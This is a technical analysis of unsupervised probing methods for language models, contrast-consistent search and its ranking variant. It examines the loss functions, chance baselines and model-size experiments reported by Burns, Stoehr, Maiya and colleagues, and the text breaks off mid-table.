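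The advantage of CCS also varied by model. CCS was 12.7 points more accurate than prompting on T5, but without T5 its average advantage was less than 2 points. Prompting was more accurate by 2.2 points on RoBERTa and by 12.9 on T0. Training CCS on all ten datasets at once raised its accuracy on T0 to 84.8%, still below the 90.5% for prompting. The term "prompting" applies only loosely to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which cannot readily answer questions as they are. The researchers first trained these models further on labelled sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then used those judgements as answers.

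These results don't test whether the gap between CCS and prompting changes with model size, because the table has only one version of each model and the six models differ in design, training text and later training. Differences in training can evidently change the gap a lot. UnifiedQA and T0 both started from versions of T5, but CCS led by 12.7 points on T5 and 1.7 on UnifiedQA, while prompting led by 12.9 points on T0. A test of scale would need several sizes of one model, all trained in the same way.

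Later results show that the performance of CCS also depends heavily on the model. Gorbett and colleagues found that CCS did not work reliably on base models, which have had no training as assistants. Its AUROC on these models was between 0.478 and 0.580, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### When the output goes wrong

A probe is most useful if it still works when the model's output is unreliable. In the misleading-prefix test on UnifiedQA, calibrated prompting lost 9.5 points of accuracy and CCS lost none. The prefix stated, among other things, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. But Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have been caused by the unfamiliar kind of prompt rather than the false statements.

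The result also depends on which hidden states the probe uses. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The prefix did not lower CCS accuracy much when the probe used hidden states from the encoder. With those from the decoder, which is closer to the output, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for prompting.

In another test, Burns and colleagues deliberately made the output uninformative. They used a DeBERTa model without the further training on sentence pairs and placed the answer word in the middle of the prompt, so the output at the last token had little to do with the answer. On product reviews, CCS reached 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for a calibrated score from the output logits. This is good evidence that CCS can find more information than the output contains, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

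The direction CCS finds can carry over between tasks. A probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. However, the researchers still computed the group means separately for each dataset.

CCS also needs little data. Stoehr and colleagues note that as few as eight contrast pairs can be enough, and a single list of eight items provides 28 comparisons, or 56 with both orders. Comparisons also have consistency rules. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to label pairs of chatbot replies. Their method, which Burns helped to develop, searches for labels that follow such rules and that the model can predict from one another. It then trains the model on those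 labels, without using a probe.

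## The ranking losses, and what they can identify

Stoehr and colleagues turned CCS into a ranking method in five ways. One keeps the yes-or-no comparison questions and trains the probe with the original CCS loss. The other four show the model one item per prompt, and each trains the probe with a different loss. Three of these four give each item a single score. The fourth, the ordinal-regression variant, also changes the probe to give each item one score for every possible rank. All five methods use a linear probe and no labels.

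| Variant | Model calls, 10 items | Model calls, 100 items | Loss terms, 10 items | Loss terms, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS loss, pairwise prompts | 90 | 9,900 | 45 pairs | 4,950 pairs |
| CCS loss, single-item prompts | 10 | 100 | 45 pairs | 4,950 pairs |
| Margin loss | 10 | 100 | 45 pairs | 4,950 pairs |
| Triplet loss | 10 | 100 | 360 triples | 485,100 triples |
| Ordinal-regression loss | 10 | 100 | 10 rows | 100 rows |

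The pairwise counts assume one question per pair, with a "Yes" and a "No" version of each. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the counts. Model calls take up most of the computation because each one runs the whole language model, while a loss term needs only a little arithmetic on stored vectors. Stoehr and colleagues trained every probe for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with Adam, a standard optimiser, at its default settings. They ran the experiments on a laptop and a single graphics card.

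### The CCS loss on pairwise prompts

The pairwise variant is ordinary CCS applied to comparison questions such as "Is Canada larger than China?" The probe estimates the probability of "Yes" for each comparison. Each item's rank then depends on how many comparisons it wins, as with prompting.

The appendix gives this estimate as ½[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)], whereas Burns and colleagues have a plus sign in place of the first minus. The minus is probably a misprint, since it would make the estimate zero for every perfectly consistent pair, whichever item ranked higher.

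The loss links the two answers to one question, but it does not link "Is Canada larger than China?" to "Is China larger than Canada?", or either question to one about Russia. A pairwise probe can therefore be inconsistent in the same ways as a prompted model. It can order two items differently when the question swaps them, and its verdicts on three items can form a cycle.

### The CCS loss on single-item scores

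The single-item prompt is "The size of Canada is", followed by a blank that a model such as DeBERTa can fill in. The probe applies the CCS formula to the hidden state at the blank, but the resulting number between 0 and 1 is the item's score s instead of a probability of truth.

Before training, Stoehr and colleagues normalise the hidden states within each list. For every coordinate, they subtract the mean over the items and divide by the standard deviation. This removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as the words "The size of", and leaves the differences between countries. Unlike the normalisation in CCS, this step doesn't need a balanced mix of "Yes" and "No" answers, because the prompts here don't include any.

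The simplest way to train this probe is to put the scores of two items, A and B, into the CCS loss:

loss = (s_A + s_B − 1)² + [min(s_A, s_B)]²

The two probabilities for a contrast pair should add up to 1 because exactly one of the statements is true. The scores of two items in a ranking, such as two countries, don't have to add up to 1. If they did, the scores of three items would have to satisfy s_A + s_B = 1, s_A + s_C = 1 and s_B + s_C = 1. The first two equations make s_B equal to s_C, and the third then makes both 0.5, so s_A is also 0.5. The only scores that satisfy all three equations are therefore equal and can't rank the items.

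| Scores of three items | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.71, 0.35, 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.29, 0.65, 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

With three items, an evenly spaced ranking has exactly the same loss as giving every item 0.5. With four items, the evenly spaced scores 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 have a higher total loss (1.78) than four scores of 0.5 (1.5). The lowest possible loss for three items is 7/17, or about 0.41, shown in the third row of the table. One item scores high in that row, and the other two have lower scores that are close together, which looks more like a division into two groups than a ranking.

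The last row reverses the scores of the third, and its loss is almost twice as high, although direction-free scoring counts the two rankings as equal. The confidence term causes this difference because it is small when a score is near 0 but not when one is near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* describes this as an unmotivated downward bias and corrects it by treating 0 and 1 alike.

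Stoehr and colleagues give a more general reason for changing the loss. CCS forces a binary choice, whereas items in a ranking can be any distance apart.

### The margin loss

A margin loss requires the scores of two items to differ by at least some amount m, which Stoehr and colleagues set to 0.2. In its usual form it needs a label. If B should rank above A, the loss is max(0, s_A − s_B + m), which is zero once B is ahead by m. Without labels, the probe's designers compute the loss for both possible orders and keep the smaller one:

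loss = min{ max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) }

This can be simplified. Let d be the distance |s_A − s_B|. One of the two differences equals d and the other −d, so the two candidates are m + d and max(0, m − d). The second is never larger, so:

loss = max(0, m − d)

Suppose three countries score 0.20, 0.55 and 0.60. The pairwise distances between their scores are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.05. Only the last is below 0.2, so the total loss is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

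Assigning the same three scores to the countries in a different order doesn't change the distances, so the total is 0.15 for all six possible orders. A loss that uses labels would change. If Russia scored 0.20 and Canada 0.55, that pair alone would add 0.55 to the loss because the two countries would be in the wrong order.

Stoehr and colleagues describe the margin as the confidence part of the loss and expect the probe to find the order most consistent across all pairs. But the simplified formula contains only distances. Each item has a single score, so the scores are consistent with one another even when the ranking is wrong.

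The margin also limits how many items can be fully separated. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, so five items can be spaced 0.2 apart (from 0.1 to 0.9, for example), but six would need a range of exactly 1. At most five items can therefore reach zero loss. That is enough for many of the adjective lists, which average 4.47 items, but the lists from Wikipedia have up to ten.

Ten items have nine gaps between neighbours. These gaps add up to less than 1, but zero loss would require 1.8, so the total loss always exceeds 0.8. Evenly spaced scores and scores at six levels, four of which hold two tied items each, both approach this limit. So on long lists, the margin loss does not favour a complete ranking over one with several ties.

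### The triplet loss

The triplet loss, which performed best on average in the experiments, compares distances instead of scores. The labelled version takes an anchor, a "positive" item that should be near it and a "negative" item that should be further away, and requires the two distances to differ by at least m. The unlabelled version again tries both assignments and keeps the smaller loss. With C as the anchor and d(C, A) for the distance between the scores of C and A, it is:

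loss = min{ max(0, d(C, A) − d(C, B) + m), max(0, d(C, B) − d(C, A) + m) }

The same algebra as before reduces this to:

loss = max(0, m − |d(C, A) − d(C, B)|)

If the anchor C scores above or below both A and B, its distances to A and B differ by the distance between A and B, and the term equals the margin loss for that pair. If C lies between them, the difference is twice C's distance from their midpoint, so C must be at least 0.1 from the midpoint.

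| Scores | Lowest item as anchor | Middle item as anchor | Highest item as anchor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even spacing gives a higher loss here than uneven spacing. With four items, the loss is zero only if the middle gap exceeds each outer gap by at least 0.2, as with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For the four countries in their correct order, a zero loss would require a wide gap between Canada and China, whose areas differ by less than 4%.

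Some of the gaps between the items' scores may come from the triplet loss, so the order of the scores is safer to interpret than their spacing. This affects one of the advantages that Stoehr and colleagues see in CCR, that a plot of the scores shows how far apart the items are on the model's own scale.

The appendix mentions, without giving a formula, an additional margin term that keeps the anchor and the positive item from getting the same score. The formula above doesn't prevent such a tie for a single choice of anchor. If the anchor and one item both score 0.2 and the other item scores 0.8, the loss is zero. The tie adds 0.2 to the loss only when the item at 0.8 is the anchor.

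If each item serves as the anchor in turn, the total loss depends only on the set of scores, as with the margin loss, so swapping Russia's and China's scores would not change the total.

### The ordinal-regression loss

The listwise variant assigns each item to a level, with as many levels as items. It uses a design called Consistent Rank Logits, or CORAL, which earlier researchers applied to estimating people's ages. For a list of K items, the probe computes K numbers per item, all with the same weights but with different constants:

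s_k = σ(w · h + b_k), with b_1 ≥ b_2 ≥ ... ≥ b_K

Each number can be understood as the probability that the item reaches at least level k. Because the constants decrease, so do the numbers, and an item can't reach level 3 without also reaching level 2. A perfect result for the four countries looks like this:

| Item | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
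| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column sum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All four countries reach level 1, three reach level 2, and so on. The loss has a consistency term, which should bring the column sums to 4, 3, 2 and 1. It also has a confidence term, which sums min(s, 1 − s) over the whole table.

The loss needs both the column-sum term and the confidence term. If every country had the row 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, the column sums would be exactly right, but all four countries would be tied. The confidence term for this table is 4. For a table filled with ones, the confidence term is zero, and only the column-sum term penalizes the table.

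The printed consistency term does not quite do what the text describes:

consistency = Σ [ (K − (k − 1)) − column sum k ], for k = 1 to K − 1

The bracketed terms are not squared or converted to absolute values, so a column sum that is too large lowers the loss. With four items, a table filled with ones would score 0 − 1 − 2 = −3, which is lower than the correct table's score of 0. Taking the absolute value of each term would change the total to 3, and squaring each term would change it to 5, so either would restore the intended behaviour. The published formula does not show which of these, if either, the experiments used. It also stops at K − 1, which leaves out the last column.

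With a separate constant for each level, the probe would need more parameters for longer lists. Stoehr and colleagues therefore generate all the constants from two trainable numbers, α and β, that control the spacing. Both start at 1, which spaces the constants evenly, so three constants would start at 1, 0 and −1.

The loss does not depend on which country has which row, whatever the exact form of the consistency term. If Russia and the United States swapped rows, every column sum and every confidence term would stay the same.

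### All single-item scores are transitive

Stoehr and colleagues introduced the ordinal loss partly to rule out cycles, arguing that pairwise and pointwise objectives do not guarantee transitivity. This is true of the pairwise probe, which judges every question separately. But the margin and triplet probes give each item a single score, so their rankings cannot contain cycles. If Russia scores higher than Canada and Canada higher than China, Russia scores higher than China. The same is true of a probe trained with the CCS loss on single-item scores, and even of one with random weights.

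According to the paper's discussion of limitations, a margin or triplet probe gives each item a single score when it makes predictions. The resulting ranking is therefore always transitive, even though training compares items in pairs or triples. The ordinal probe also ranks items by w · h, since its constants are the same for all items, but its loss adds pressure to spread the items over separate levels.

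A lack of cycles is therefore no evidence that a single-item probe has found the right criterion, because a probe that ranked the countries by the length of their names would also produce no cycles.

### A low loss does not identify the right order

The margin, triplet and ordinal losses depend only on the set of scores, not on which item has which score. They could still favour the right order if a linear probe were unable to produce the wrong ones, but for short lists it can usually produce them all. Stoehr and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from elementary linear algebra.

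In a two-dimensional example, the normalised hidden states are (1, 0) for Russia, (0, 1) for Canada and (−1, −1) for China. With weights (u, v), their scores before the logistic function are u, v and −u − v. By choosing u and v, we can make these scores any three numbers that add up to zero.

| Weights | Russia | Canada | China | Order | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Russia, Canada, China | 0 |
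| (0, 1.39) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Canada, Russia, China | 0 |
| (1.39, −1.39) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Russia, China, Canada | 0 |

Reversing the signs of the weights gives the other three orders, also with zero loss. If the three states lay on a single line, the probe could produce only one order and its reverse, which scoring that ignores direction would count as the same. The second coordinate lets the probe produce all six orders.

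Real hidden states have many more coordinates, 768 in the small DeBERTa and GPT-2 models that Stoehr and colleagues probed. To give ten items chosen scores, a probe must satisfy ten linear equations with 769 unknowns, the weights and the constant. A solution exists for every choice of scores unless the states happen to be arranged in a special way. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and for each order there is a probe with the same loss as the probe that ranks the items correctly.

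This problem also affects pairwise prompts. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant. The probe only has to output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the opposite for the rest. The proof doesn't establish whether a linear probe can express such a pattern. For a single ranking task it nearly always can, because ten items give only 90 hidden states when each pair appears in one order. The probe could therefore fit almost any set of verdicts, including one with many cycles.

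On a list of five items or fewer, training runs that end in completely different orders can all reach a margin loss of zero, so keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, does not solve the problem.

### What selects an order instead

If CCR still ranks items correctly, something other than the loss must favour the correct order. The likely candidates are the prompt, how salient the criterion is in the hidden states, how training proceeds and the use of many lists at once.

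Salience matters because of how training moves the weights. As long as two items are less than 0.2 apart, the margin loss separates them further in whatever order they already have. Near the start, when the scores are still close to 0.5, a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights roughly in proportion to this sum over all such pairs:

Σ (state of the higher-scoring item − state of the lower-scoring item)

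The sum tends to be largest along directions in which the items differ most. If the countries' hidden states differ mainly by size, the probe is likely to move towards size. But the random starting weights determine which item counts as the higher one, and the probe stops moving once the items in every pair are far enough apart. On a short list, that can happen early in the 200 epochs, before the most salient direction dominates.

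Schouten and Bloem measured this pull for CCS on film reviews. With the consistency term alone, the learned weights had almost no component along the directions of largest variation. With the confidence term alone, their average cosine similarity to the first principal component was above 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. Like the confidence term, the margin loss falls as scores spread out, so it probably has a similar bias towards salient features. No one has shown that this bias is equally strong for rankings.

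The prompt can make the criterion more salient. "The size of Canada is" calls for information about size at the blank, whereas the word "Canada" alone might bring up language or climate just as strongly. But single-item prompts lack an advantage of contrast pairs. The two versions of a yes-or-no question differ only in the answer, so few features other than truth can distinguish them once normalisation has removed the effect of the answer word. The prompts for Canada and China differ in everything the model associates with the two countries, including how often their names appear in text, which Chan and colleagues found was the first cue small models used to compare countries. A probe that ranked countries by how often they are named could have the same loss as one that ranked them by area.

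Seemingly minor technical settings may then affect the result. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* notes that, for CCS, the prompt, the optimiser and the model can affect which of the many low-loss probes training finds, and that no theoretical argument guarantees it will be the desired one. Stoehr and colleagues did not tune the margin, the learning rate or the starting weights because they had set aside no data for tuning, but early trials suggested that tuning would improve CCR. Tuning for accuracy would require some correct rankings, so the method would no longer be fully unsupervised.

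Training one probe on many lists constrains it more, because the same direction has to spread out the items in all of them. Stoehr and colleagues tried this with four-fold cross-validation. They trained on three quarters of the lists in a dataset, tested on the remaining quarter, and rotated until every list had been tested. How much this constrains the probe depends on the number of items.

| Dataset | Lists | Average items per list | Approximate items in training |
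|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives by intensity | 38 | 4.47 | 127 |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 69 | 9.23 | 478 |
| People and organisations by importance in a news text | 362 | 7.50 | 2,036 |
| Product reviews by rating | 805 | 5.00 | 3,019 |

For the adjectives and the Wikipedia lists, there are fewer training items than the 768 dimensions, so a linear probe could generally fit an arbitrary order for every list at once. It could not do this for the news texts and reviews, but even there, a low loss shows only that the probe has found a feature that varies within most lists. For reviews, that feature could be length rather than rating.

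Unlike the loss, above-chance accuracy on new lists is evidence of a shared ranking feature, because an arbitrary order fitted to the training lists should not carry over to new ones. That feature may not be the intended one, since a feature that merely correlates with the criterion would also carry over. Stoehr and colleagues report that their probes found ranking properties shared across tasks, particularly when the tasks were similar, as the adjective lists and the reviews are.

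They also reply to the objection that CCS may pick up the most salient feature instead of knowledge. They think CCR is less exposed to this problem because their main aim is to predict rankings accurately, which they can check on new lists. That is a reasonable defence of CCR as a tool for producing rankings, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the probe reads out what the model knows about area or wealth. A probe that tracks a correlated feature can also produce accurate rankings until it is tested on items that the feature orders differently from area or wealth.

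## The first head-to-head experiments: DeBERTa, GPT-2 and MPT-7B

Many wrong orders reach the same loss as the right one, so only experiments can show whether CCR finds correct rankings. Stoehr and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2023, comparing prompts and probes on the same lists.

### Three models and six datasets

The smallest model was DeBERTa-base, with 100 million parameters. It is an encoder, which sees the text on both sides of a blank and predicts the missing word. GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and MPT-7B (7 billion) are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. None of the three had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks, so a prompt could work only if the right answer was a likely piece of text.

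Three of the datasets test stored knowledge, and the other three supply the necessary information in the prompt.

| Dataset | Source of the answer | Lists | Average items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers by size; adjectives by sentiment | Stored knowledge | 2 | 6.00 |
| Adjectives by intensity | Stored knowledge | 38 | 4.47 |
| Facts from Wikipedia | Stored knowledge | 69 | 9.23 |
| Colours by popularity; people by wealth | Text in the prompt | 2 | 6.00 |
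| Product reviews by rating | Text in the prompt | 805 | 5.00 |
| People and organisations by importance in a news text | Text in the prompt | 362 | 7.50 |

Stoehr and colleagues left out lists with fewer than four items and lists with ties. The reviews come from Trustpilot, where customers give one to five stars, so a list of five reviews without ties has one review at each rating.

One of the stored-knowledge tasks is to order the numbers 1, 10, 100, 500, 1000 and 10000. In the colour task, the model reads a short text in which most students chose blue as their favourite colour, followed by red and then yellow, while brown ranked lowest, green second lowest and purple third lowest. The model has to reverse the second half of this description to get the correct order, which is blue, red, yellow, purple, green, brown.

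Both tasks have shortcuts. Sorting the numbers by digit count puts 14 of the 15 pairs in the right order and leaves only 100 and 500 tied. Sorting the colours by where the text first mentions them gets 12 of the 15 pairs right, for a tau of 0.6. A good score on either list is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found quantity or popularity.

In the main experiment, Stoehr and colleagues trained a separate probe on each list, without labels, and scored its ranking of that same list. They repeated everything five times and reported means and standard deviations. The standard deviations measure how much the results vary with chance elements such as a probe's starting weights, but not how much they would vary with different lists.

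That matters most for the two hand-made datasets. The main results are averages over the three datasets of each type. If each dataset counts equally, two of the 109 stored-knowledge lists make up a third of that group's average, and two of the 1,169 lists in the other group have the same weight.

### Results by model, task and prompt

CCR probing outperformed prompting on DeBERTa and GPT-2. On MPT-7B the gap was narrower, and Stoehr and colleagues conclude only that probing did at least as well as prompting. They suggest that the gap narrowed because the larger model's stronger reasoning improved its prompted answers.

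Among the probes, the one with the triplet loss did best on average. This can't be predicted from the loss formulas, since neither the triplet loss nor the margin loss favors the correct order. The triplet loss may move the weights further towards the features that vary most between items, but the experiments did not test that.

Both prompting and probing did worse when the answer was in the prompt than when it depended on stored facts, and DeBERTa's scores fell the most. The drop can't be attributed to the source of the information alone, because the two groups of tasks also differ in subject. Judging which organisation matters most in a news story is a different skill from knowing that "tiny" is stronger than "small".

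Listwise prompting did worst of the three forms of prompting. Stoehr and colleagues expected it to do worse than pairwise prompting, but were surprised that it also did worse than pointwise prompting. They mention position bias, the difficulty of calibrating listwise answers and a lower tolerance of errors as possible explanations.

The wording of the listwise prompt may have contributed. "Order by size" doesn't specify whether the largest or smallest item comes first, and Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that this can confuse a model. Suppose a model picks Russia first because it is the largest country, then the United States because it is the smallest of the four, and then Canada and China. Compared with the correct largest-first order, two of the six pairs are wrong, which gives a tau of 1/3. Reversing the list lowers the tau, so direction-free scoring can't fix an order that mixes both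 directions.

Adding "largest first" to the prompt might have raised the scores. Stoehr and colleagues see the problem as a point in favour of CCR, which they consider less sensitive to prompts. That is a fair practical argument, but the unclear prompt weakens the inference that the hidden states contained information the model could not produce when prompted. Pairwise prompting is the better comparison here because its question makes the direction of the ranking clear.

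The prompting experiments also used one template for each form, whereas Burns and colleagues used about nine prompts per dataset to test CCS. Different wording could have improved or worsened the results.

Stoehr and colleagues estimated the most that a probe could extract by training supervised probes on the correct order of each list and testing them on the same list. They reasoned that if a prompt were entirely random, even a supervised probe could not tell the items apart. That is true if the prompt produces the same hidden state for every item, but if it produces a different random state for each one, the probe can still fit almost any order of ten items.

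So we can learn little from these ceilings about what a model knows. The triplet loss did not have the highest ceiling, so its supervised probe scored below perfect even with the answers available. A linear probe could generally have fitted those answers, so the shortfall probably comes from the loss and the training rather than from missing information in the hidden states.

### What guessing scores when direction doesn't count

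Stoehr and colleagues reverse a predicted order whenever the reverse scores better. They give 50% as the baseline for pairwise accuracy and 0 as the baseline for tau, but under this rule random guessing scores above both baselines on average.

Four items have 24 possible orders. The table groups them by how many of the six pairs are wrong.

| Wrong pairs | Number of orders | Tau | Tau in the better direction |
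|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 2 | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| 1 or 5 | 6 | 2/3 or −2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 or 4 | 10 | 1/3 or −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If every order is equally likely, the average in the last column is:

(2 × 1 + 6 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 + 6 × 0) / 24 = 0.39

That corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 69%. The same calculation for longer lists gives lower values:

| Items | Average tau from guessing | Average pairwise accuracy |
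|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 60% |

Averaging over five runs doesn't remove the inflation if each run is scored in its better direction. Stoehr and colleagues say they chose tau partly because it does not depend on the number of items, but its chance level depends on that number when the direction isn't fixed. A tau of 0.35 would be below chance for a list of four items and well above chance for a list of ten.

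These figures assume a separate choice of direction for each list. The paper doesn't specify this, but the design of the main experiment makes it hard to avoid, because each list has its own probe and which end of the probe's scale means "high" is arbitrary. A single choice for the whole dataset would reverse about half the rankings, even if every probe had found the right axis.

The inflation also makes moderate scores look better than they are. A method that orders a fifth of four-item lists correctly and guesses on the rest would average a tau of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.51, only 0.12 above pure guessing.

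Guessing alone could not have produced CCR's lead over prompting on tau. Every method's output becomes a ranking, and the same rule scores prompts and probes, so a guessing prompt and a guessing probe would have the same average tau. The rule tends to help the weaker method more, which would make a real lead look smaller.

Pairwise accuracy gives a less fair comparison. A method that scores single items always produces a complete ranking, so its results on different pairs are linked, whereas a pairwise method can judge each pair separately. Guessing at random on each of the 45 pairs in a list of ten, then taking the better direction, would give an average accuracy of 56%, compared with 60% for a random ranking. The chance baseline on such lists is therefore about four points higher for a single-item probe than for pairwise prompting, and the gap is about the same with four items.

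CCR probes also have a practical drawback that neither measure captures, which is that the order they produce may be upside down. Someone who wants to know which lake is deepest needs the direction as well as the order, and a pairwise prompt supplies both. Stoehr and colleagues argue that the missing direction matters less for rankings than for true and false statements, because a person can read the order directly and interpret its two ends afterwards. This is easy for countries ranked by area, but for a list that nobody has ranked before, the person needs to know the answer to at least one comparison.

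### The test on new lists

The four-fold test was the stricter experiment because it scored each probe on lists it had not been trained on. The two hand-made datasets have only two lists each, too few for a four-way split.

In the main experiment, the probe can learn a different feature for each list, perhaps area for countries and fame for lakes. Some of those features will happen to match the criterion, and choosing the better direction then raises the score. In the four-fold test, the probe has to use one set of weights to order lists it was not trained on, so a good score is stronger evidence.

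Sharing the weights could also remove most of the inflation from guessing. Each test set of reviews has about 201 lists of five. If the direction is chosen once for all of them, lucky and unlucky guesses nearly cancel, and guessing gives an average tau of about 0.02, compared with 0.33 if the direction is chosen separately for each list. The description of the scoring rule doesn't specify which method was used.

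One direction should be enough for the reviews, which all run from bad to good, and for the adjectives, which run from mild to strong. The Wikipedia lists are harder because they include rankings as different as lakes by depth and Roman emperors by date, and "deep" and "early" need not lie at the same end of a scale. A probe could find useful information about both and still need a different direction for each. This may partly explain why the shared ranking features that Stoehr and colleagues report were clearest for the adjectives and reviews.

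They also found that CCR was not far behind supervised probes on new lists, especially in datasets with few lists. Their explanation is that a probe trained without labels is less likely to overfit, meaning to fit quirks of its training data that don't carry over.

CCR may also have come close to the supervised probe because the supervised probe was weak. The adjective lists provide so few training items that a supervised probe can fit them perfectly and still do badly on new lists. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare both probes with the chance level for the same lists, as well as with each other.

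Overlap between lists, on the other hand, could favor the supervised probe. The Wikipedia dataset has one list called "Countries by size" and another called "Countries by area". If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the supervised probe has already been trained on most of the answers. The CCR probe has been trained on the countries but not their order, so it gains much less.

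The four-fold charts compare CCR only with supervised probes. The comparison with prompting comes from the main experiment, where each probe was trained on the list it ranked. The evidence for a general ranking direction therefore comes from a different test than the evidence that probing beats prompting. Running the prompts on the same held-out lists, with one choice of direction for the whole set, would have tested both claims together.

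### What three models can show about size

The idea that probing helps small models most comes from the narrower gap on MPT-7B. Stoehr and colleagues conclude that CCR outperforms prompting "especially for smaller language models". In the abstract of the first version, they reported that CCR outperformed prompting in the same model and "even performs on a par with prompting much larger language models". In the abstract published in March 2024, they omit the comparison with larger models and state that CCR does better than prompting, or at least equally well, across models and datasets.

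The first version makes a claim about efficiency, that probing a small model's hidden states can work as well as prompting a large model. The second version's claim is about the gap between probing and prompting within each model, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether a model has more ranking knowledge than its answers show. A small model's probe could match a large model's answers simply because those answers are poor.

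The section on models in the later text still reflects the first comparison. It introduces MPT-7B as a source of prompting results to compare with the two small models, but the results also include probes on MPT-7B. That description may be left over from a design in which MPT-7B was only prompted.

If probing a model with 100 million parameters does about as well as prompting one with 7 billion, and probing the larger model does only slightly better than prompting it, then CCR gains little from a model about 70 times the size. This is surprising, because a larger model should have stored more facts about lakes and stadiums. "On a par" may cover sizeable differences, or CCR may have missed much of what MPT-7B had stored.

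The second possibility is plausible because Stoehr and colleagues used the same untuned probe settings for every model, which may not suit them all equally. MPT-7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, while those of the two small models have 768. At its default settings, Adam initially changes each weight by about 0.001 per step, whatever the size of the gradient. Because a probe on MPT-7B has over five times as many weights, a single step can move an item's score more than five times as far. Nobody has checked whether this hurt the probes on MPT-7B. If it did, part of the narrowing came from worse probing rather than better prompting.

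The models also differ in much more than size. DeBERTa and GPT-2 are nearly the same size, yet DeBERTa's scores fell more when the answer was in the prompt. Something other than parameter count must have caused that, such as the difference between filling blanks and predicting the next token, or their training text. GPT-2 and MPT-7B are more comparable because both are decoders, but MPT-7B is newer and has different training data as well as 56 times the parameters. Comparing only two sizes also can't show whether the gap keeps shrinking, levels off or widens again as models grow.

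Instruction tuning could change the result even if the model stayed the same size. It is meant to improve how a model responds to prompts, and it may do so without adding much knowledge about countries or lakes. If so, it would narrow the gap between probing and prompting by improving only the prompting results. Stoehr and colleagues left tests on instruction-tuned and larger models to later work, so their results apply to models that could only continue a text or fill in its blanks.

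## Comparisons across model sizes: probes and prompts as judges of text

The 2023 experiments covered too few models to separate the effect of size from the models' other differences. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters and compared sizes only within a family. The models acted as judges, choosing between two texts on a quality such as coherence. Enough of these choices rank a set of texts, as with countries or lakes, but here most of the information the model needs is in the prompt.

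### How the two methods judge a pair

The prompt contains two texts, labelled Choice 1 and Choice 2, and the question of which is more coherent. To make a contrast pair for the probe, the researchers add the beginning of an answer, "the more coherent summary is Choice", and end it with "1" in one version and "2" in the other. They take the last layer's hidden state at the final digit of each version, normalise the two states as in CCS and subtract one from the other.

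The unsupervised probe is the first principal component of these differences, the variant that Burns and colleagues had tried alongside CCS. The supervised probe fits weights to the same differences using correct answers:

probability that Choice 1 is better = σ(w · (normalised "1" state − normalised "2" state))

For prompting, the researchers compare the model's probabilities for "1" and "2", then swap the texts, ask again and average the results. Both methods therefore run the model twice per comparison, once for each ending with the probe and once for each order of the texts with the prompt.

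The probe and the prompts both correct for position bias, so if the probe does better, uncorrected position bias in the prompts can't be the reason. In the probe, a constant preference for the first text adds the same vector to every difference. Subtracting the group means removes that vector, provided the better text comes first about half the time.

As with CCS, someone still has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "Choice 1 is better", but with thousands of comparisons in a dataset, this decision hardly inflates the score.

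The main experiments used seven datasets. MT-Bench contains pairs of chatbot replies judged by a panel of people. NEWSROOM, SummEval and HANNA contain human ratings of summaries or stories for qualities such as coherence, and the researchers converted these ratings into pairs. The last three datasets test common sense. In ROCStories a judge picks the more fitting end to a story, in MCTACO the more sensible answer to a question, and in CaTeRS the event that comes first.

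### Results from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters

Maiya and colleagues scored the judgements by F1, which combines precision and recall. A perfect judge scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5 when both answers are equally common. On MT-Bench, both probes reached about 0.8 and outperformed prompting. The comparison on the other six datasets covered all four families.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Unsupervised probe compared with prompting |
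|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | Better at both sizes |
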